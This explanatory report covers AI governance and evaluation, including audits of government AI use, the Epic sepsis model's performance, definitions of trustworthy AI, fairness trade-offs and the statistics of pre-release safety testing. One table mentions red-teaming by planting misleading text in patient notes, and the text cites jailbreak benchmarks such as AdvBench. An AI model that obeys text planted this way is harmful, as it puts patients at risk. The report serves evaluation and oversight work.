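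Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, was more careful. It ran the second version silently from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to doctors, before it considered using the model in care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for nearly 200,000 hospital visits. At one threshold the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find each case. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. A silent trial takes months, but it lets a hospital test the model without exposing patients to bad alerts.

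Hundreds of hospitals relied on the model for about three years before outsiders showed how badly it could perform. None of these studies counted how many patients the model harmed. Doctors can spot sepsis without an alert, and they presumably caught many of the cases the model missed.

### Government audits

Public auditors can compel an agency to hand over its records, which makes their findings stronger evidence than survey answers. In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported on the country's tax office, which had 43 AI models of its own in use in May 2024. By August 2024, 74% of its models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. The tax office may have tested these models in other ways, such as for accuracy, but it had started using them without completing this assessment. It agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

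Other government bodies, like the tax office, lacked formal checks. The law firm Mallesons cites an earlier ANAO finding that, of 56 Australian government bodies using AI in 2023–24, 36 had a policy for governing it and only 15 had one for assuring it. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that auditors in the United States found a similar problem at the Internal Revenue Service, which has hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

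Ontario invited bids from makers of AI scribes for doctors, assessed the products, and approved 20 suppliers despite the results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that officials had noticed errors, including invented information, in the notes that most of the approved products wrote. Eleven of the 20 suppliers had submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five had not supplied the security and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required.

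The same audit found that civil servants often bypassed the official process. Ontario had approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but unapproved sites accounted for 94% of their use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025. A government that assesses only the systems it buys will miss most of this use.

Incomplete public records make it harder to tell how common such cases are. In August 2026 the auditor for the Australian state of New South Wales examined ten agencies that make significant use of AI. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, all ten keep a register of their AI, but uses that have not been formally assessed tend to be missing from it. Gliddon's (2026) *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* also reports that agencies did not consistently register every use. Outsiders are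 therefore least likely to find the unassessed systems.

Some agencies also lack clear instructions on when to assess a system. Queensland's auditor recommended that the state government clarify when agencies should use its AI risk assessment, including "retrospective application", according to the Queensland Parliament. This suggests that agencies had put some systems into use without assessing them first. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a watchdog criticised the state's technology agency for unclear AI rules and a lack of guidance on risk assessment. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published that same month by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the US Department of Defense's responsible AI programme was short of suitable staff and that its main forum lacked defined roles, while the department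 was trying to speed up its use of AI.

Auditors tend to focus on places where they expect to find a lot of AI or a lot of problems. ANAO started with the tax office partly because it uses so many kinds of AI. The audit's 74% figure is good evidence about that agency, but not an estimate for governments in general.

An emergency call centre in Ohio, which serves a city of 900,000 people, introduced an AI translator so that people could text 911 in 55 languages. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit that Court and Downing made to the centre with two colleagues in September 2025. The supplier had given the staff no evaluation data, and nobody was measuring whether the tool met its goal of faster responses. The city had no AI policy for its departments, though the state had one.

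Two of the visitors had trouble texting in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali. The tool handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. A few native speakers found these problems in an afternoon, so the city could have found them before the launch with little effort. Court and colleagues did not report that the translator had harmed anyone, and callers who can speak safely can still use human interpreters.

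### Counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, contains 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI. People submit cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, often from press reports, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. This process is slow and favours well-known cases and the English-language press. Editors also add older incidents as they learn of them, so the totals for past years can change.

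The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the news in many languages and collect reports of incidents. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total. That is more than the other database recorded in all of 2025, but the gap reflects the difference in methods more than a difference in how many incidents occurred.

Both counts are rising sharply, but neither measures how risky AI systems are. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

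recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but nobody has good enough figures for AI use and press coverage to separate their effects from a change in risk. For illustration, if AI use grew by 30% and journalists' growing interest in AI raised the share of harms reaching the database by 20%, the count would rise by 56% even if each use were as safe as before. In the business survey, the share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8% in both years, although those that had incidents tended to report more of them.

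Many harms never reach either database. A patient whose discharge letter omits a test result is unlikely to make the news, and the family doctor may never learn that AI wrote the letter. One entry can also cover many events. The AI Incident Database's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) is a copy of the Becker's article, which the editors filed under a single incident about the sepsis model's high error rates. The model had missed 1,709 cases at the Michigan hospital alone. Legal duties to report incidents could fill some of these gaps.

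The counts also include harms that no deployer's assessment would have prevented, because the people using the AI were doing what they intended. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include fraudsters who used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to win the trust of fans, and criminals who built copies of a bankrupt retailer's website with implausibly large discounts. To learn how often organisations cause harm by skipping an assessment, a researcher would have to exclude such crimes and find out what each remaining organisation had checked before it deployed the system.

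## What governance texts mean by trustworthy AI

An organisation assessing an AI system has to decide which properties to check. Testing for accuracy, for example, would not have covered the questions in the data ethics assessments that Australia's tax office left incomplete. Governments and standards bodies tend to use the word "trustworthy" to cover all these properties. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme and its European partners, describes a growing consensus on principles such as fairness, transparency and robustness. Organisations still struggle to apply those principles in daily work, and trustworthiness has no universally accepted definition.

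Trustworthiness is also easy to confuse with trust. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whatever would justify that reliance. When the Groningen reviewers said whether they trusted the tool's discharge summaries, their answers measured trust but didn't show how often the summaries were trustworthy. Doctors who trust a poor tool will miss its errors, and they will waste time rewriting a good tool's letters if they distrust it.

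### Four definitions

Fifty-two experts appointed by the European Commission wrote its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. They set out seven requirements for ethics and robustness and leave lawfulness to existing law.

Governments adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which has five principles, in 2019. They revised it in May 2024, partly because of generative AI. The revised text covers misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, and calls for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed the principles.

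The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems and treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the rest.

The shortest definition comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards together. Their 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". NIST took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from this vocabulary, but did not adopt the definition of trustworthiness.

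| Text | What trustworthy AI involves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | None, though the EU's AI Act draws on it |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Not binding, but a political commitment |
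| NIST, 2023 | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; fairness, including control of harmful bias | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022 | Meeting stakeholders' expectations verifiably; the relevant properties depend on the context | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it |

The lists overlap heavily, but a system could satisfy one and not another. For example, an accurate and secure chatbot that uses a great deal of electricity could have all seven of NIST's characteristics but fall short of the European and OECD texts, which cover the environment. The European guidelines make human oversight a separate requirement, while the OECD treats it as one safeguard for human rights, and NIST mentions human intervention mainly as a way to keep systems safe and correct their errors.

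The ISO/IEC definition has no fixed list of criteria, so whether a system is trustworthy depends on whose expectations count. A discharge tool could save time, as a hospital may expect, but fail to produce the complete follow-up plan that the family doctor expects. The definition also requires that outsiders be able to verify that expectations are met. If a company tests its model thoroughly but publishes nothing, the model may be safe, but outsiders cannot verify that, so for them it is not yet trustworthy in the ISO/IEC sense. By this standard, late and missing safety documents are a failure of trustworthiness even when the private tests were good.

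NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice on the framework's website, but has not yet replaced it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported in April that NIST was still building on the 2023 version, with a guide for sectors such as energy, water and transport. NIST's main web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are the same.

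The instruction to NIST conflicts with the revision that the OECD, of which the United States is a member, made a year earlier. That 2024 revision added misinformation and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. Governments can therefore agree on the word "trustworthy" and still disagree about what it covers. Of the seven characteristics, fairness seems the most likely to change in NIST's revision, since the section on it discusses equity and how AI can worsen existing disparities.

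### From a principle to a number

A company cannot test a system for "robustness" until someone specifies what to measure and what result is good enough. In Europe, turning the principle into a test takes several stages.

The expert group wanted systems to behave reliably as intended, minimise unexpected harm and prevent "unacceptable" harm. The OECD wants systems to function appropriately and not pose "unreasonable" risks, including under foreseeable misuse. Applying either wording mainly requires judging what counts as unacceptable or unreasonable. In July 2020 the expert group followed its guidelines with a checklist that organisations can use to assess themselves. The checklist turns the principle into questions about a system, but it has no pass mark.

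The AI Act turns the principle into a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Providers must tell deployers, such as hospitals, what levels they tested for. The Act does not define an appropriate level, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure one.

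Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. ISO and IEC already have guidance on the robustness of neural networks, the 24029 series, which covers statistical, empirical and formal methods. One property that a formal method can check is stability, meaning that small changes to an input leave the output the same:

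f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x

Here x might be a patient's readings and f(x) the model's decision whether to raise an alert. If ε allows blood pressure to vary by two points, roughly the error of a cuff, a stable model makes the same decision anywhere in that range. An engineer can run this test for thousands of patients and report the share for whom the decision is stable. But the standard leaves its users to choose ε and the share that counts as a pass.

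The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". When Wong and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model in four health systems, the AUC varied fairly little between them, but nurses at the worst site would have had to check about twice as many alerts for each real case as nurses at the best. Part of that difference probably comes from how common sepsis is at each site. A company could cite the AUC to call the model robust while a critic cited the alerts to dispute it, and both would be using accurate figures.

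The texts specify the kind of property to measure, and sometimes the method, but not the metric or the threshold. NIST explicitly leaves both to "human judgment". RAi UK similarly found that people still have to link principles to measurable factors case by case.

There are good reasons to leave the threshold unspecified. A sepsis alarm and a film recommender should not have the same one, and a number written into law in 2024 might be obsolete by now. But the provider, who wants to sell the system, is then often the first to set the threshold. RAi UK points out that flexible rules also leave critical decisions to judges, who may have little technical advice. A regulator for a single sector is better placed to set a number, because it can consult people who know the consequences of, for example, a missed case of sepsis.

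Regulators have set a numerical test for fairness in hiring. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule". They would generally treat a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate was below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer hires half the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold. Anyone with the hiring records can check this quickly. The rule is crude because it doesn't account for whether the rejected women were qualified, but employers know in advance what ratio will attract attention.

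### Conflicts between the properties

The same employer might pass a different fairness test, because measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will fall ill in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 200 people will fall ill, and in group B, 100 will. The model treats the groups equally in two respects: in each group, it catches 80% of the people who will fall ill, and half of its alerts are correct.

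| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will fall ill | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 80 |
| False alerts | 160 | 80 |
| People who will stay well | 800 | 900 |
| Share of well people who get a false alert | 20% | 8.9% |

Healthy people in group A are more than twice as likely to get a false alert. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this follows from the arithmetic:

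false alert rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

where p is the share of the group who will fall ill, v is the share of alerts that are correct and s is the share of cases the model catches. If p differs between two groups while v and s are the same, the false alert rates must differ too, unless every alert is correct or the model catches nobody. Better engineering can shrink the difference but cannot usually remove it.

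*‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a critique by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions, argues that "getting rid of bias" is not a feasible goal, so policymakers have to choose which biases to accept and give their reasons in public. If a law simply requires a system to be "fair", whoever picks the metric makes that choice instead.

These properties can also conflict. The AI Index chapter in which Stanford HAI counted the missing safety results also reviews three studies of such conflicts. In one of them, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of facial data and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. For privacy they used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that nobody can identify an individual's data in the result. This improved privacy on all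 four datasets but made the models less fair, less explainable and less accurate, by up to 33 percentage points. Training for fairness worked on only the dataset with the most demographic imbalance, and it reduced explainability and robustness on all four.

Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals and other institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data. Stronger differential privacy, which adds noise to protect patients' data, reduced the accuracy of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans by 14.8 percentage points. Large institutions had enough data to offset the noise, but missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data, so patients at small hospitals were harmed most.

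The evidence from chatbots is weaker. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models and found that GPT-4 scored highest for robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic text. Mistral 7B was robust but scored only 0.39 out of 1 for avoiding toxicity. The comparison does not show that making a model more robust makes it more toxic, because the models came from different companies with different priorities, and Mistral may have done less safety training.

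Stanford HAI's summary that training for one property "consistently degraded others" is too strong for this evidence. Kemmerzell and Schreiner also trained their models on more varied images, which improved explainability and accuracy as well as robustness, but slightly reduced privacy and fairness. Wasif and colleagues found that encryption kept fairness more stable than noise did, though it needed two to three times the computing power. Some of the conflicts therefore depend on the method, and an organisation with a larger budget can avoid some of the losses. Most of the experiments also involved narrow tasks, so the losses may be quite different in size for a general-purpose model.

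### What the texts offer for settling conflicts

The OECD describes its principles as complementary and asks readers to consider them as a whole, which is little help to a hospital that must choose between protecting privacy and reducing missed diagnoses. NIST gives examples of conflicts, including one between privacy and accuracy when data are sparse. It adds that analyses can reveal a trade-off but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should be transparent about how it reaches that answer and able to justify it.

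NIST's text also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is hard to reconcile with its position that some characteristics can matter more than others in a given setting. Suppose an update to a hospital's model improves its already excellent accuracy but slightly reduces its mediocre explainability. The update makes the model less trustworthy if the weakest characteristic sets the limit, but it may make the model more trustworthy if the hospital weighs the characteristics by importance.

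The EU expert group went furthest, asking organisations to identify the conflict, weigh it against the risk to fundamental rights, document the decision and keep reviewing it. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, it said, the organisation should not develop or use the system in that form. On paper, this is a clear instruction to stop, but the developer decides whether a trade-off is acceptable.

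This advice is all about procedure. It has some value, because a patient group or an auditor can challenge a written decision to trade 15 points of accuracy for privacy, but not one that an engineer made by accepting a default setting. Comparing such decisions across companies is much harder. Stanford HAI found no shared framework for measuring the trade-offs, so two hospitals could report different figures for the same choice.

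### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

Some critics think that even a perfect list of properties would not make an AI system trustworthy, because machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust. Their argument builds on a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they would have been inconvenienced, but he would not have let them down, because he had never undertaken to be their clock. They relied on him without trusting him in this respect. The argument against "trustworthy AI" then goes roughly as follows:

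1. To trust someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, is to count on them to honour a commitment, so that failing to do so would be a betrayal.
2. Only an agent that can care about a commitment, or answer for breaking it, can honour or betray one.
3. AI systems cannot do either.
4. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and no AI system is trustworthy.
5. Calling AI trustworthy directs at a product the trust that belongs to the people and institutions behind it, and makes it easier for them to avoid blame.

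The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that trust is a relationship between peers, whereas AI is a set of techniques for building software. If a company keeps good records of how it built and tested its software, a court or regulator can hold the company to account, and nobody has to trust the software.

Mark Ryan, a philosopher, reached a similar view in *In AI We Trust* (2020), which criticises the EU expert group by name. He divides theories of trust into affective, normative and rational ones. Affective theories require the trusted party to act from goodwill, and normative theories require that we can hold it responsible for doing what it ought to do. AI systems meet neither requirement. They do satisfy rational theories, which define trust as predicting good performance from past evidence, but Ryan considers this a form of reliance that philosophers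 have mislabelled as trust.

Defenders of the term can reject the argument's first step. People speak of trustworthy brakes and trustworthy maps without supposing that either has motives. They mean that relying on them is warranted, and the governance texts use the word in this sense. The phrase "meeting stakeholders' expectations verifiably" does not require a system to care about those expectations. On this reading, the argument is correct about betrayal but does not apply to the texts.

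Ryan would answer that the accurate word is then "reliable", but that word is too narrow, because a hiring tool could reliably reject qualified women. The texts need a term for systems that are also fair, private and lawful, and "trustworthy" works as well as any other. The expert group also conceded part of the objection in its glossary, where it noted that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines and extended the term to the people and processes behind a system.

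Bryson and Ryan argue for their claim about blame but offer no measurements. The claim is plausible, and the lists show how it could be true. NIST includes "accountable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, although it adds that accountability also concerns the system's external setting. Software cannot explain its conduct to a judge or pay a fine. If a discharge letter has "severe" where the record has "moderate", only Epic, OpenAI, the hospital or the doctor can answer for it. A buyer would do better to read the lists as two sets of questions, one about how the product performs and the other about who will answer when it fails.

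### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on technology and law at Oxford, accept that the term "trustworthy AI" can make sense but object to how European law uses it. Their *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) argues that the Act treats trustworthiness as the same thing as acceptable risk. One stated aim of the Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. To do this, it sorts uses of AI by risk, bans some, and allows high-risk systems onto the market once a conformity assessment shows that they meet its requirements. One requirement is that the risk remaining after safeguards must be "acceptable".

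Laux and colleagues see two problems with the EU AI Act treating AI as trustworthy when its risks are judged acceptable. Experts and companies make that judgment, while the people exposed to the risk may disagree or may never hear of the decision. And whether a product can be sold is a yes-or-no decision, but trust comes in degrees and depends on a person's history with the institution that uses the product. Someone whom a welfare office has treated badly has little reason to trust its software, even if the software has passed a European assessment. From a review of research on AI in the public sector, they conclude that the EU is overselling how much the Act can increase citizens' trust.

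The Act is justified in using acceptable risk as a legal test, but not in calling the systems that pass it trustworthy. A law needs a line that inspectors can enforce, and an inspector can examine a company's risk file but not whether each citizen's trust is deserved. The Act also requires record-keeping, human oversight and information for deployers, which give people other than the provider some means of checking the system. But acceptable risk is a minimum for going on sale, and a hospital that reads it as a recommendation could skip the local test that would have shown how a model performs on its own patients.

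### The charge of ethics-washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry" in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), an article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Ethics-washing means using ethical language to improve an image or to delay regulation. Metzinger counted four ethicists among the group's 52 members, alongside many representatives of industry. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The final text reduced them to examples of "critical concerns".

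The commercial motive was explicit. The draft that the European Commission published for comment in December 2018 proposed to "use ethics as inspiration to develop a unique brand of AI". The OECD likewise hopes to make trustworthiness a "competitive parameter" in the global market. The group's defenders would say that the idea is meant to work this way, with companies earning money from trustworthy products if customers prefer them.

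In 2024 the EU passed the AI Act, which refers explicitly to the guidelines. This supports the guidelines' defenders on one point, because if the guidelines were meant to replace regulation, they failed. The Act bans social scoring, one of the red lines Metzinger had failed to keep in the guidelines, but it exempts military systems and so doesn't cover autonomous weapons, his other example. It also partly answers a question AlgorithmWatch raised about the framework, namely what an untrustworthy AI would be and what legal consequences it would have.

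The commercial argument is less convincing, because it works only if customers can tell whether a product labelled trustworthy really is. Testing costs money, so a company that tests carelessly can charge less than a careful one and still call its product trustworthy. The AI Index's table of safety benchmarks is nearly empty, so it gives buyers very little to compare.

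## How tests before release work and what they cannot show

Buyers would still have to work out what each score meant even if developers reported results for every safety benchmark in the AI Index's table. A score depends on the tasks the testers chose, how they ran the system and what they counted as a failure. A hospital that knows these details can judge whether a supplier's result applies to its own patients, and how many dangerous errors the system could still make after passing every test.

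### An evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides evaluation into three stages: choosing an objective and suitable tasks, running the test, and analysing the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has published a more detailed guide, *Best Practice* (2026). For example, a hospital might follow these steps to find out how often a tool like Groningen's makes a dangerous error in a discharge summary.

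The hospital first has to define "dangerous error". It might choose "a statement or omission that could lead the family doctor to give the wrong treatment". That covers writing "severe" instead of "moderate" or leaving out a follow-up plan, but not clumsy wording. If the hospital measured something vaguer, such as "quality", the score would combine harmless and dangerous faults, and nobody could tell from it which kind the tool makes.

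Next, the hospital needs test cases. It could use past patients' records and have clinicians agree on what each letter should contain. The cases should vary in difficulty, because a saturated test, which every system passes, can't show which system is better. A ready-made benchmark is cheaper, but the hospital would have to check that its tasks resemble writing discharge letters.

Staff then run the tool on every case with the prompt and settings that doctors will use. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the International Network recommends several runs per case. If staff adjust the prompt during testing, they need separate cases for the final score, or they will fit the prompt to the test. As a starting point, the guide suggests 70–80% of the cases for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test.

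Reading thousands of letters takes a long time, so many evaluators have a second language model grade them. Someone then has to compare a sample of its grades with those of human experts. Automatic grading can also lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a grading model can reliably check that a letter has a follow-up section, but may be poor at judging whether the plan in it is right.

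Finally, the hospital decides what result is good enough, preferably before it sees the scores. The network's guide does not cover this step. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

strength of evidence needed = (cost of releasing an unsafe system ÷ cost of an unnecessary delay) × prior odds that the system is unsafe

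If releasing an unsafe tool would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the hospital initially considers the two equally likely, the test result must be 100 times as likely from an acceptable tool as from an unsafe one to justify release. Suppose an unsafe tool makes a dangerous error in 1% of letters and an acceptable one in 0.5%. The hospital would need 915 tests without a dangerous error. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need 9,204, and if they were a hundred times lower, 92,097. Somebody still has to judge how much worse an unsafe release would be than a delay, but the formula makes that judgement explicit, so others can challenge it.

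### Kinds of evaluation

| Kind | What testers do | Example for discharge letters | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give every system the same fixed tasks and score them in the same way | Summarise 1,000 standard patient records | Failures on tasks outside the set |
| Capability test | Look for the most a model can do, often by improving the prompt or adding tools | See whether the model can spot two notes that contradict each other | How the model usually behaves |
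| Red-teaming | Play the part of an adversary and search for ways to make the system fail | Plant misleading text in a patient's notes | How often the failure would occur in normal use |
| Trial with real users | Observe people using the system, or compare people with and without it | Count the errors left after doctors on two wards have edited the drafts | Rare failures, because most trials are small |

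These categories overlap, and testers often use a benchmark to measure a capability, but they measure different things. A capability test may show that a model could give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, while a trial called a human uplift study shows whether novices with the model get further than novices with an internet search.

A benchmark can estimate how often the discharge tool's drafts contain errors, but only a trial with doctors can measure how often doctors miss those errors. Mass General Brigham's silent trial of the sepsis model used live patients, so the data were realistic, but it could not show how staff would respond to the alerts.

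### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tool makes no dangerous errors in *n* tests. If its true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the error rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one error in n tests would have been more than 95%.

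Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists also use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

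After 3,000 clean tests, the tool's error rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a national health service that used it to produce 20,000 discharge summaries a day would have 20 dangerous errors a day.

| Tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Dangerous errors that could remain, at 20,000 summaries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 2,000 a day |
| 299 | 1% | 200 a day |
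| 2,995 | 0.1% | 20 a day |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 a day |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 every 50 days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. As *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, puts it, "a bound is not a measurement". The table also counts errors in drafts, not injured patients.

Reviewers in the Groningen study found no invented information in 292 of the tool's summaries. The rule gives an upper limit of about 1% (three divided by 292), so the result is compatible with some 200 summaries a day containing invented information if a whole country used the tool. The study set out to compare the quality of the letters, so it didn't need the far larger sample required to rule out rare errors.

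To show a failure rate below one in a million, the health service would need about three million tests without a failure, which is 150 days of its entire output. At ten minutes per letter, clinicians would need half a million hours to check them. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that, for software in general, a target of one failure in a billion would require about three billion runs without a failure.

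Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight published test sets for language models. Seven have at least 299 questions, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% if the model makes no failures, but they are too small to rule out rarer failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of giving none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Even on the largest set, with 2,100 questions, the chance is 12.2%. If the model fails once in 10,000 prompts, the chances rise to 94.9% and 81.1%.

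Kaur denies that such benchmarks are worthless, and the figures support that view for common failures. But it is a mistake to report "no harmful answers" for a rare danger without considering how many prompts the testers used. Showing that a new model is better than an old one is even harder. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

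### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that the cases are a random sample of real use, that the graders notice every failure and that the system does not change after testing. A hospital's test is likely to violate all four assumptions.

Letters from the same ward are not independent, because the patients have similar illnesses and the same few doctors write the notes. If the tool handles one of those letters well, it will probably handle the next one well too, so the second test adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

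effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With 3,000 letters in groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of letters is about 880. The upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors rises from 0.1% to 0.34%, or 68 a day. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but it shows how quickly similar cases reduce the value of a large test.

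Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that, on four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of these were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

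Test cases can also differ from real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The difference is partly by design, because most real users aren't trying to get a harmful answer, and Kaur had no comparable collection of real attacks. More generally, tests put no limit on the error rate for kinds of cases they leave out. If a hospital's 3,000 test cases produce no errors but include no transplant patients, the hospital has to either assume that the tool works as well for transplant patients as for everyone else or test it on them.

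Graders also miss dangerous errors. If they notice only 60% of them, the upper bound on the error rate after 3,000 tests with none found rises to 0.17%, or 33 errors a day. The Groningen reviewers did not have the full patient record, so they may have caught less than 60% of some kinds of error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting its finding of no harm.

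If the hospital reserves 20–30% of its 3,000 cases for the final test, as the International Network suggests, only 600 to 900 cases count towards the upper bound on the error rate, which is then between 0.33% and 0.5%. If the hospital finds an error, changes the prompt and reruns the same cases, an error-free result no longer supports that bound, because staff have fitted the prompt to those cases.

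### One model in eight set-ups

Even on a fixed set of cases, testers must choose among many reasonable ways to set up a system. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured how much that choice can matter, using GPT-4o, the model behind Groningen's tool, to sort 1,200 questions into 21 policy topics. Members of parliament had asked British prime ministers these questions between 1997 and 2008, and human coders had already labelled them for a research project. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the human coders' labels.

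The main set-up gave GPT-4o a description of each topic, a rule for choosing between topics and six worked examples. Two alternatives left out the examples, and one of those also left out the rule. Others had the model reason before answering, included the historical period or the speaker's party, or allowed free-text answers. A government department could sensibly have picked any of the eight set-ups.

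Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the set-ups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the set-ups disagreed on the labels for 24.3% of the questions. For example, in 2006 a member asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five set-ups filed the question under law and crime, as the human coders had, and three under social welfare. Both labels are defensible, but the choice affects which topic appears to get parliament's attention.

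Agreement between the set-ups did not guarantee accuracy either. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the set-ups all use the same model, so they can make the same mistakes.

Yorke also ran the main set-up five times without changing anything, with the model's randomness set to zero. Two runs still disagreed on 2.78% of the labels on average, and 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once. The other set-ups disagreed with the main one on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels.

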